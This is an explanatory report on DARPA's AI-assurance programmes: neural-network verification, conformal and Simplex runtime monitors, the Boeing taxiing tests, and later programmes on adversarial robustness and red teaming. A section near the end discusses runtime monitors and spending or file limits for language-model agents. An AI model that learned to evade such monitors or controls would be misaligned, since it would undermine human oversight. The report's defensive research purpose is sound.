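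The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists more than twenty tools. Berkeley's VerifAI uses formal models of a system's surroundings to search for failures in systems with learned components. Another tool proves properties of a vehicle's equations of motion, then generates monitors that check whether the real vehicle follows those equations. Revel trains a controller by trial and error inside a "shield" that blocks unsafe actions even during training. Other tools translate questions about a neural network into constraint problems, for which efficient solvers already exist.

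The largest network that Vanderbilt University reported verifying was VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers, 138 million parameters and 1,000 output categories. The university's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* gives a target of less than 60 minutes for verifying networks of this size. In Karsai and colleagues' example, NNV took 574 seconds on one processor core to prove that the network would not change its answer.

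NNV proved a very narrow property. The test used one picture and one pattern of noise, which a standard attack had chosen to confuse the network. NNV considered every picture made by adding up to a fifty-millionth of that noise to the original, so the pictures varied in only one direction. The set had split into only eight pieces when it left the network, so hardly any of the network's units can have been undecided. A larger disturbance would leave many more units undecided, and the work could grow enormously. The result shows that the software can process a network with 138 million parameters, but it is poor evidence that the network would withstand a real attack. The same method produced counterexamples for VGG19, a slightly larger related network.

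*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a summary by the programme, also claims credit for a community of researchers "in AI safety" and for a competition in neural-network verification. So a defence-funded programme was describing its own work as AI safety. The competition held its second round in 2021, and the report is on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal.

### Vanderbilt's toolchain on the underwater vehicle

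Northrop Grumman's vehicle had to inspect seafloor structures, such as pipelines, without a map. Vanderbilt's toolchain, ALC, covered the whole process of building and checking the learned parts.

The engineers began with a diagram of the vehicle's sensors, software and connections, and the toolchain generated the outline of the code from it. The toolchain then ran many simulated missions under varying conditions and recorded the data. The engineers trained a network on this data and trained a monitor to go with it. They then tested the network in the simulator, measuring, for instance, how far the vehicle strayed from the ideal path and whether it kept the pipe in view.

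ALC stored every data set, setting and version of the network, so an engineer could trace a network back to the data used to train it. This recovers some of the traceability that aviation inspectors rely on, though it does not link requirements to the network's weights.

Vanderbilt also applied reachability analysis to the vehicle. A perception network reduced the sonar readings to a few numbers about the pipe and any obstacle, and a second network used these to set the speed and heading. The researchers analysed the second network together with a model of the vehicle's motion and proved that the vehicle would not hit the obstacle. The proof covered only a single step, and as the cart example shows, one safe step does not guarantee the next. It also left out the perception network, which was the harder part to specify.

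The Vanderbilt Institute for Software Integrated Systems' *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* explains how software called ReSonAte used the assurance case during a mission. ReSonAte calculated the current risk from the vehicle's state, the monitors' readings, signs of faults and an estimate of the surroundings, and checked whether the design-stage guarantees still held. For example, if the water turned murky and the monitor no longer recognised the sensor data, the estimated risk would rise and the vehicle could change its plan.

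DARPA reported that the learned components significantly cut the time and energy the vehicle needed and let it do in one mission what would typically take several. These results concern how useful the vehicle was and are not evidence about how often it would fail.

### What the conformal monitor guarantees

Vanderbilt's monitors relied on conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual a new input is compared with past examples. The engineers set aside calibration examples and gave each a strangeness score. For images, they used a second network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, so the difference between the original and the copy serves as the score. A new image gets a p-value, which is the fraction of calibration images that are at least as strange.

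Suppose the monitor has 99 calibration pictures and raises an alarm only when a new picture scores as stranger than all of them. If the new picture comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100. This holds for any scoring method and any kind of data.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the examples would be just as probable in any other order. It limits false alarms but not the number of dangerous inputs the monitor misses. It also does not show that the network's answer is right, because a network can be wrong about an ordinary picture. Vanderbilt describes the monitor's output as the degree to which users can trust the network, which is more than the mathematics supports.

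Exchangeability is a problem for vehicles because each video frame closely resembles the one before. Karsai and colleagues acknowledge this and use two workarounds. In one, the monitor generates several rebuilt versions of the same frame and gives each a p-value. The p-values are not truly independent, since all the copies of an odd frame are likely to look odd. In the other, the monitor uses a short run of frames, which the researchers assume are exchangeable because the camera captures frames much faster than the scene changes.

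Either way, the monitor multiplies together factors of the form εp^(ε−1), one for each p-value p, and averages the product over all values of ε between 0 and 1. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, each factor averages 1, so the total does not tend to grow. A run of small p-values makes it grow quickly. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, whereas a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence passes a threshold. Because engineers tune that threshold on data and the p-values may not be independent, the simple 1-in-100 guarantee does not carry over to the alarm.

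The researchers tested the monitors on a simulated car that had to brake for a stopped vehicle about 100 metres ahead. They trained its vision network on 8,160 pictures with little or no rain, then made the rain heavier. They reported few false alarms and short delays. But the car started at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour and the camera took 20 frames per second, so the car could cover about 14 metres in ten frames. That is a substantial part of the distance to the obstacle, and it weakens the assumption that little changes from one frame to the next. The rain also affected the pictures but not the car's grip on the road.

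### The scaling objection

The main objection to this line of research is that it worked on small networks with simple specifications and does not extend to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Size is part of the reason. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16.

Faster computers would not remove the other obstacles to using reachability analysis on a chatbot. The method needs a set of inputs, which engineers can define for the cart as a range of gaps and speeds, but no such range contains all the ways of wording a request for help with a crime. It also needs an unsafe set. For the cart, this can be "less than 2 metres from the wall", but nobody can list the harmful answers a chatbot might give, and whether an answer is harmful may depend on who reads it. Finally, the method needs equations of motion. Physics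 provides these for a vehicle, but there is no comparable model of how people act on a chatbot's answers.

Engineers in the programme replied that they needed to assure the whole system, not the network by itself. Karsai and colleagues demonstrated this with a one-tenth-scale racing car steered by a large image-processing network, which they did not try to verify. Before the car carried out a steering command, software calculated every position it could reach in the next moments. If any of them overlapped an obstacle, a slower and simpler controller took over. The car crashed only when it ran without this check. Over 20 runs with each of two learned controllers, the check took roughly 7 to 20 milliseconds on average.

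The check uses only the command and a model of the car, so the size of the network makes no difference. It would work just as well if a language model were steering. This approach works well for machines with known physics, a clearly defined set of unsafe states and a safe fallback. It is much weaker for a chatbot, which has none of the three, although an operator can still restrict which files or tools a language model may use.

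DARPA's leadership also considered the whole system. In July 2020 the acting director, Peter Highnam, said that neural networks were "not robust yet", according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA Eyes More 2022 Funds To Improve AI Reliability* (2020). Asked about trusting one's life to an autonomous system, he said he would not do so "without having humans involved, without having controllers".

Verification tools have improved since the programme ended. By 2025 they could handle image networks with millions of parameters and some small transformers, the type of network that language models use. They still mostly prove local properties, such as that a small change to a particular input cannot change the output, or that a small controller keeps a well-understood machine within limits. Verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete, and with every known method the work grows exponentially with the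 size of the network in the worst case. In 2026 the tools remain most useful for small networks inside physical systems, which is what DARPA commissioned them for.

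## Runtime assurance tested on an aircraft steered by a neural network

Boeing's test system in the Assured Autonomy programme was an aircraft that used a camera to steer itself along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from the images, and nobody could prove that the estimates would always be right. One team therefore built verifiable software around the unverified network. They used the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance in which a monitor switches between an untrusted high-performance controller and a simple trusted one.

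### Using a simple controller to supervise a complex one

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software safely while it runs. Its co-author Lui Sha, later at the University of Illinois, is the researcher most associated with the idea.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains runtime assurance with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but nobody can verify it, and the other is slow but proven correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, then checks in a single pass that they are in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

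A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore rejects a command only if the simple controller might be unable to handle the resulting state. It allows any other command, even a poor one. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex but should stay within the range of conditions that a second controller, which uses methods from the older 747, can handle.

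The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

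### The switching condition and the proof

A monitor must intervene before the machine enters an unsafe state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. No controller can prevent the crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller while the system can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the backup controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. The main controller keeps control only if every state the system could reach before the next check is recoverable. For the braking car in the first section, the recoverable states are those where the longest stopping distance is no greater than the gap, so the barrier certificate for the brakes also determines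 when the monitor applies them.

The proof of safety is by induction:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. Suppose it is in a recoverable state at one check. If the monitor leaves the main controller in charge, the next state is recoverable, because the monitor has just confirmed that. If the backup takes over, the next state is recoverable by definition.
3. The system is therefore in a recoverable state at the next check, and by the same reasoning at every later one.

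Every recoverable state is safe, so the system never becomes unsafe. The proof assumes nothing about the main controller, so engineers can replace the controller without repeating the proof. If they relied on a count of failure-free trials instead, they would have to restart the count after every update. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller.

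Like the braking proof, this one needs an accurate model of the machine. It also assumes that the monitor and backup run on time in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee is lost if an operating system fault crashes either one. A verified kernel such as the one HACMS used can help prevent this.

### The black-box variant

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that for many machines with complicated motion there is no direct method for building a trusted backup controller. In their variant, neither controller has to be proved safe. The monitor checks each action before the machine carries it out, as on Vanderbilt's model racing car, but it also always keeps a plan that it has already found to be safe, such as "brake, then stay stopped".

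In each cycle, the main controller proposes a command. The backup controller, which may itself be a neural network, proposes a plan that begins with that command and ends in something the machine can safely do forever. The monitor works out where the plan would lead and replaces the stored plan with it only if it is safe. The machine then carries out the first command of the stored plan. The stored plan is safe at the start and only another safe plan can replace it, so the same induction works even if both controllers produce nonsense.

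The method requires more computation while the machine runs. If a check takes too long, the monitor abandons it and follows the stored plan. A car's plan can end at the roadside and a drone's at a landing site. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending each aircraft's plan in a circle that does not cross the others. They applied the method to simulated groups of F-16s with neural-network controllers. The networks alone caused a collision, but with the monitor, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

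A monitor that rejected every new command would satisfy the safety theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller always keeps control if its commands are recoverable and the backup controller and monitor are both as good as they could be. Real components will fall short of that, so some interventions will be unnecessary.

### An aviation standard for runtime assurance

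ASTM International, a standards organisation, adopted the approach for aviation in its standard F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), set out how a developer could show a regulator that a drone with software too complex to certify would still fly safely. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time and allows upgrades to the complex software after certification.

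Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that the monitor and backup must meet the level of assurance that the complex software would otherwise have needed. Developers must then list the conditions in which they want to use that software, such as a range of speeds. For every condition, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must build it or prohibit the aircraft from operating in that condition.

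An aircraft can have several monitors, and their outputs may conflict. The revised standard requires the developer to set clear priorities among them so that the switch always receives one unambiguous instruction, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration between monitors among the problems that need more research.

### The taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace worked on Boeing's taxiing system with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) reports that their demonstration followed the 2017 edition of F3269. Darren Cofer of Collins, who had also worked on HACMS, writes in his slides, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), that the design had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and avoid unnecessary stops.

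Three monitors estimated how far the aircraft was from the centreline, each with conventional software that engineers could verify:

- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's measured velocity over time to get its position. It was the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor looked for the painted centreline with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It took over if GPS failed or had the larger error, and it also corrected the GPS monitor's position.
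- The inertial monitor worked from measured acceleration, and was the last resort when the other two were unavailable. It started from the best estimate that either of them had given.

The order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. A velocity measurement error of 0.1 metres per second puts the position off by 1 metre after ten seconds. An acceleration measurement error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts it off by 5 metres in the same time, and that position error grows with the square of the time.

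A selector continually chose the monitor with the highest confidence in its estimate. A contingency manager used that estimate to predict where the aircraft would be if it stopped, and issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The backup therefore changed the aircraft's speed, and there was no second steering system. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, and helped determine when the aircraft could return to normal speed.

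The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code was correct. They checked the architecture with AGREE and built the assurance case with Resolute. Both tools had been used in HACMS, which is direct evidence that tools passed from one defence programme to the next. The central idea predated both programmes, and Sha had named Cofer as a collaborator in 2008.

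To test the design, the team deliberately trained a flawed version of the network, using only morning pictures, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The network behaved unsafely without the monitors, but when they were running, the system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The monitors also handled a network trained only on afternoon pictures that had to steer at noon.

Cofer presented these results as videos and gave no figures for how often the monitors missed a problem or stopped the aircraft needlessly. It is also unclear from the slides whether the aircraft was real or simulated. The demonstration is good evidence that the parts worked together and could catch a badly trained network, but it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

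Boeing and Collins later went further. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated machine-learning-based taxiing on a real Cessna Caravan, in a project with the European aviation regulator. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) describes a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route. The runtime software predicted both routes and chose between them, and the tests again included a deliberately defective network.

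### Searching for failures in simulation

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team from Berkeley, Santa Cruz and Boeing studied the taxiing network, TaxiNet, without adding a monitor. The team used Berkeley's VerifAI tool to search for conditions in which the network failed. Boeing at first withheld details of the training pictures, so the university researchers did not know where to expect gaps.

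Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In a flight simulator, the team varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and direction, and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline and 30 degrees off course, the team gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there afterwards.

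In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. When the researchers repeated the failed runs using the true position and direction instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft always met the requirement. The fault therefore lay in the network, not the steering controller.

TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway near an intersection with another runway, where the painted markings were obscured. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated, and the researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which crossed the picture as the sun moved. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

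They then trained new versions on the same number of pictures, chosen to cover a wider range of conditions.

| Version of the network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra pictures from around the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

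Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but even the last version typically strayed several metres near the intersection. It also did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the team continued training the version with an 82% success rate on more pictures of the intersection, and its success rate fell to 73%. Fixing one failure can cause others, as Littlewood and Strigini had warned about ordinary software.

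Fremont and colleagues concede that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype. In the best version, one run in 200 left the runway, or one departure per 100 minutes of taxiing. The starting conditions were deliberately difficult, so the rate in normal use could be much lower, but it would have to be many orders of magnitude lower to approach aviation's usual targets. The search was a good way to find and diagnose faults, but a runtime monitor would still have to handle those that remained.

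The search also reveals a weakness that the monitors could share with the network. Obscured markings would also be a problem for a computer-vision monitor, so the aircraft would need GPS or inertial measurements at the intersection.

### Where the switching point lies

The aircraft's speed and direction determine when the monitor has to act. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) models the sideways movement of a taxiing aircraft as the product of its speed, the time and the sine of the angle between its direction and the centreline.

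An aircraft moving at 10 metres per second and 5 degrees off course drifts sideways at about 0.87 metres per second (10 × sin 5°). If the backup needs 4 seconds to stop the aircraft, it may drift another 3.5 metres. If the runway edge is 10 metres from the centreline, the system must therefore switch to the backup by the time the aircraft is 6.5 metres from the centreline.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases, with the same brakes, so that halving the speed halves the stopping time.

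| Speed | Angle off course | Sideways drift | Stopping time | Drift while stopping | Latest switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5° | 0.87 m/s | 4 s | 3.5 m | 6.5 m from the centreline |
| 5 m/s | 5° | 0.44 m/s | 2 s | 0.9 m | 9.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 15° | 2.59 m/s | 4 s | 10.4 m | None |
| 5 m/s | 15° | 1.29 m/s | 2 s | 2.6 m | 7.4 m |

At 10 metres per second and 15 degrees, the calculation gives no safe switching point, even on the centreline. Halving the speed restores a wide margin, so a command to slow down is useful on its own.

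These figures ignore the aircraft's slowing as it brakes, which makes them cautious, but other assumptions make them optimistic. If the monitor's position estimate could be wrong by 1 metre, the first switching point moves from 6.5 to 5.5 metres. If the monitor also checks only once a second, the aircraft can drift another 0.87 metres between checks, and the switching point falls to about 4.6 metres. The calculation also assumes that the runway is dry and that the aircraft turns no further off course while it stops. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers a harder case, with a wet runway at dusk and a speed of 25 knots (about 13 metres per second).

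*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes monitors for a similar taxiing network. One example rule raises an alarm when the aircraft has been more than 10 degrees off course for more than ten seconds. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft at that angle drifts 8.7 metres sideways in ten seconds, so on this runway the alarm could come too late. The rule was one of several, and a separate limit on distance from the centreline would catch the problem sooner.

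### What runtime assurance needs, and what a language-model agent has

The taxiing aircraft suits runtime assurance because engineers can define its unsafe states in metres, measure its position without relying on the network, and usually make it safe by stopping it. These conditions may not all hold for other machines.

Reliable measurement is often the hardest part to provide. Cofer's 2020 slides raise the question of whether a monitor and backup can be simpler to verify than the network they supervise. On a runway they can be, without making the network unnecessary, because steering needs more precision than monitoring. A position estimate that is wrong by 2 metres cannot keep an aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but it can warn that the edge is near. A car that has to recognise pedestrians may have no simple independent check of this kind.

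Some researchers therefore try to make the network's own output easier to check. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that locates several points on a runway and estimates its uncertainty about each. The system rejects faulty outputs by looking for measurements that do not fit together, a method adapted from the one satellite-navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. This check can miss an error that shifts all the points consistently. In 2023 Cofer still expected complex vision networks to be a challenge wherever aviation requires the highest levels of assurance.

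Language models raise the same questions when they act as agents, choosing and carrying out actions such as running commands, sending messages or moving a robot. Little changes when the model controls a robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to machines whose controllers include large general-purpose models, with a verified controller as the backup.

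An agent that works only with software partly meets the conditions. Some unsafe states are easy to define, such as a deleted database or a payment above a fixed limit. The computer can directly observe the actions that lead to these states and hold each one until a check is complete, much as in the black-box variant. But harmful messages are as hard to define for a monitor as for reachability analysis, so a monitor for them would probably have to be another trained model, which would itself need assurance.

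Stopping is often a safe fallback for such an agent, but it cannot undo a message already sent, and it may leave a half-finished change that is worse than either the old version or the new one. The monitor would have to identify in advance which actions are recoverable, and it cannot calculate this as it can for an aircraft, because the agent has no equations of motion.

Sha's 2008 paper includes a case closer to this than the aircraft is. After surgery, a patient can press a button to get more of a potentially lethal painkiller. Nobody can verify the patient, so the rest of the system has to be safe whatever the patient does. An operator's limits on which files an agent can access or how much it can spend work the same way, as long as software outside the model enforces them. These limits don't prevent harm the agent can do while staying within them, such as giving a user false information.

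## DARPA's later AI assurance programmes, from GARD to CLARA

DARPA began funding other ways to make AI trustworthy before Assured Autonomy finished. Between 2019 and 2026 it issued calls for five programmes that extended this research beyond vehicles and accidents to deliberate deception, language models and software that plans supply lines.

| Programme | Call and planned length | Question | Evidence |
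|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | February 2019, 48 months | Can a trained model resist whole classes of deceptive input? | Measured accuracy under known attacks |
| Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) | June 2022, 48 months | Is a system that combines learning with explicit reasoning more robust and easier to assure? | Proof, then attack |
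| Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) | June 2024, 36 months | Can mathematics predict what a generative model can do? | Theorems, then measurement |
| Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) | March 2025, 24 months | How vulnerable is military AI in the field? | Attack |
| Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) | February 2026, 24 months | Can machine learning rest on logic, so that its outputs come with proofs? | Proof, plus measured error rates |

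### GARD and deceptive inputs

GARD dealt with adversarial robustness, the ability of a system to keep working as intended while someone tries to make it fail. DARPA (2019) announced the programme with the example of a stop sign with small visual alterations. A person could still read the sign, but a self-driving car's software classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, describes an arms race in which attacks soon got past each new defence. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that would work against broad categories of attack, and a testbed for comparing those defences.

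The main score was the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovered. It is calculated as (M − P)/(N − P), where N is a model's accuracy without an attack, P is its accuracy under attack with no defence, and M is its accuracy under the same attack with the new defence. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10% and a defence brings it back to 66%, the score is 56/80, or 0.7, which was the threshold for the second phase. The final threshold of 0.95 would require the defence to bring accuracy back to 86%.

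A second score divided the new defence's gain by the gain from a standard existing defence. The final goal was 3 for images and 100 for sound and video. A defended model under attack can hardly do better than a model that isn't attacked, so a score of 100 is possible only if the existing defence recovers less than about 1% of the lost accuracy. DARPA therefore evidently thought that defences for sound and video barely existed.

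Even a perfect score in GARD would apply only to the attacks tested, despite the word "guaranteeing" in the programme's name. GARD used published attacks and did not let its teams develop new ones to advance their research. DARPA asked theorists for bounds on how well defences could perform, but also acknowledged research suggesting that attacks on deep neural networks may be inevitable.

This was work for machine-learning researchers. Intel announced that it would lead one team with Georgia Tech. Bruce Draper, a computer science professor with a background in computer vision and reinforcement learning (Open Source Initiative, *Episode 6*), took over as programme manager. DARPA (2021) publicly released the programme's tools and data, including Armory, a testbed for repeatable evaluations of defences (DARPA, *GARD*), and APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool object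 detectors in the real world.

### ANSR and the limits of a safe fallback

ANSR grew directly out of Assured Autonomy. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) credited the earlier programme with real progress but identified two shortcomings. First, engineers could find defects in a trained network but could repair them only by retraining. Retraining could fail, as it had in one attempt on the taxiing network. Second, a vehicle whose monitor keeps handing control to a backup stays safe but may never complete its mission.

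DARPA therefore wanted a different kind of learner. Symbolic reasoning uses explicit rules, equations or short programs, which people can read and software can analyse. DARPA (2022) argued that engineers can assure such systems but that the systems cope badly with real-world uncertainty. Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense, contained tens of millions of rules and was still inadequate for many real tasks.

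DARPA's sketch of a hybrid alternates between two training steps. First the network adjusts to the data, and then software searches for a combination of equations or programs that reproduces the data. This symbolic description feeds into the next round, and training ends when the description stops changing. Engineers can check it against a specification. One precedent DARPA cited was a controller that learned its behaviour as a small, verifiable program and did not crash in an unfamiliar environment. The study behind it introduced Revel, which is also in Assured Autonomy's catalogue of tools.

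ANSR required researchers to use formal analysis to map an "assured region" of behaviour in which the system provably met its specification, and to estimate the risk outside that region. A red team would then challenge these claims, for example by changing what was in a scene and how it moved. The target was for performance to fall by less than 5%. The final test was to be a live exercise in which an autonomous system surveyed a dense city without help.

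DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the research institute SRI International as the teams developing assurance methods. The first three had worked on Assured Autonomy. All four also worked on algorithms, alongside groups from UCLA, Carnegie Mellon and other universities. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* puts the institute's funding at $5.4 million.

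### AIQ and the mathematics of test results

With AIQ, DARPA turned to generative AI, which produces text or images. DARPA's *AIQ* criticises the usual practice of testing models with quizzes designed for people, because a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. Patrick Shafto, the programme manager, thought the solution "all boils down to math", according to DARPA (2024).

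DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) suggests several mathematical tools, including Lipschitz continuity. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K × d. If K = 2 and a model scores 0.9 on one question, it must score at least 0.7 on every question within a distance of 0.1, so a single test gives a minimum score for all of them. Defining distance between questions so that K stays small is difficult, because adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

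AIQ's theorists had to prove results about how performance on some problems carries over to others. Evaluators would then withhold some test results and check whether the theory predicted them to within 5%. If a model solved 80% of the withheld problems, the prediction would have to fall between 76% and 84%. This check is useful because a theorem's assumptions may not hold for a real model. But passing would be little evidence that the theory works for problems unlike the ones withheld.

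The call was unusually explicit about disciplines. DARPA expected experts in areas such as pure or applied mathematics, theoretical computer science or statistics to lead the theory teams, and computational, cognitive or behavioural scientists to do the evaluation. It had told applicants to budget for a start in January 2025, but SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) dates SRI's contract to 15 May. *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), from the software company Kitware, announced the company's $3.7 million contract to evaluate AI for the programme and introduced MAGNET, its toolkit for the job.

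### SABER and attacks in the field

According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers had demonstrated attacks on AI mainly in controlled conditions, so nobody knew how much such attacks threatened military systems in use. The programme aimed to build a model red team for the Pentagon. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a series of exercises against existing autonomous ground vehicles and drones.

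In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Nathaniel Bastian (2025), an Army officer and the programme's manager, set out a score for measuring success. It rises when attackers do more damage to a system's performance, or do it faster or more cheaply, and the target was a 40% improvement over nine months. A higher score therefore means a better red team, but the vehicles become safer only if their developers fix the weaknesses the attackers find.

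SABER's attackers start without access and have no proof to test, unlike the HACMS Red Team. The programme recruited specialists in cybersecurity, electronic warfare and physical manufacturing as well as people who study attacks on AI. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) required each team to have at least three senior members with SECRET clearance, so some of the evidence may never become public. SABER covered only systems that interpret data, such as those that recognise objects, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that language models were out of scope.

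### CLARA's definition of assurance

CLARA made proof central again, but its proofs were of a different kind from those about vehicles. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans". Software must be able to prove that each output follows from the system's knowledge, and people must be able to understand the proof. This definition is narrower than the usual engineering one, under which a long record of failure-free trials could also contribute to assurance.

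In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, programme manager Benjamin Grosof (2026) describes a banking pilot that wrote a US Federal Reserve regulation as logical rules. The software showed how it reached each answer in terms a compliance officer could understand, and people could correct individual rules. According to Grosof, it was roughly 1,000 times faster than the largely manual alternative and produced about a hundredth of the false alarms. Grosof's own discipline clearly shaped the DARPA call. Grosof had led the paper on that pilot, and CLARA also builds on ErgoAI, a reasoning system that is the subject of several of Grosof's publications.

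Unlike regulations, most of what a neural network learns does not consist of rules. CLARA therefore requires teams to combine machine learning tightly with automated reasoning, software that derives conclusions from explicit statements by the rules of logic. Each team must combine at least one kind of each in the first phase, and at least two kinds of machine learning and one of reasoning in the second. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* lists neural networks, which include language models, and reinforcement learning among the accepted kinds of learning, and logic programs and classical logic among the kinds of reasoning.

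One of Grosof's examples of a tight combination is DeepProbLog, a system that trains a neural network and logical rules together. In a standard demonstration, the system is trained on pairs of pictures of handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum. Suppose the network gives the first picture an 80% chance of being a 3 and a 20% chance of being an 8, and the second a 90% chance of being a 5 and a 10% chance of being a 6. Only 3 + 5 makes 8, so the probability that the sum is 8 is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the correct sum is 8, training adjusts the network to raise that probability, which raises the probabilities it gives to 3 and 5. The network learns to read individual digits without labels for them because the rule for addition is part of its training.

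The proof in this example covers only the addition. If the network mistakes an 8 for a 3, the system produces a valid proof of the wrong sum. DARPA partly addresses this by saying that systems should report how uncertain their probabilities are, for example with upper and lower bounds, but this helps only if the bounds are correct.

### CLARA's computing limits and terms

Logical reasoning can take an impractically long time, so CLARA requires it to run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the amount of knowledge supplied. If the time grows as n², doubling the knowledge quadruples it, whereas under 2ⁿ growth, which is not polynomial, adding a single item doubles it. The limit applies to drawing conclusions in the first phase, and also to training in the second.

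Grosof illustrates the difference with 600 statements, each true or false. A table that gives a probability for every combination needs 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, a number with more than 180 digits. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 tables of 2¹⁰ entries are enough, for a total of 61,440 entries. When a prospective applicant raised the concern that real statements may not divide so neatly, DARPA replied that systems could learn the structure from data, and that it expected this to be one of the programme's technical challenges.

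Another method lets the software mark a statement "undefined" instead of working out whether it is true. This saves time but leaves some questions unanswered, so a system could meet the time limit and still be unhelpful. To guard against that, DARPA also requires each system to make no more errors than the best existing ones and to make more reliable decisions, including in unusual cases. In the second phase, it must also learn from less training data.

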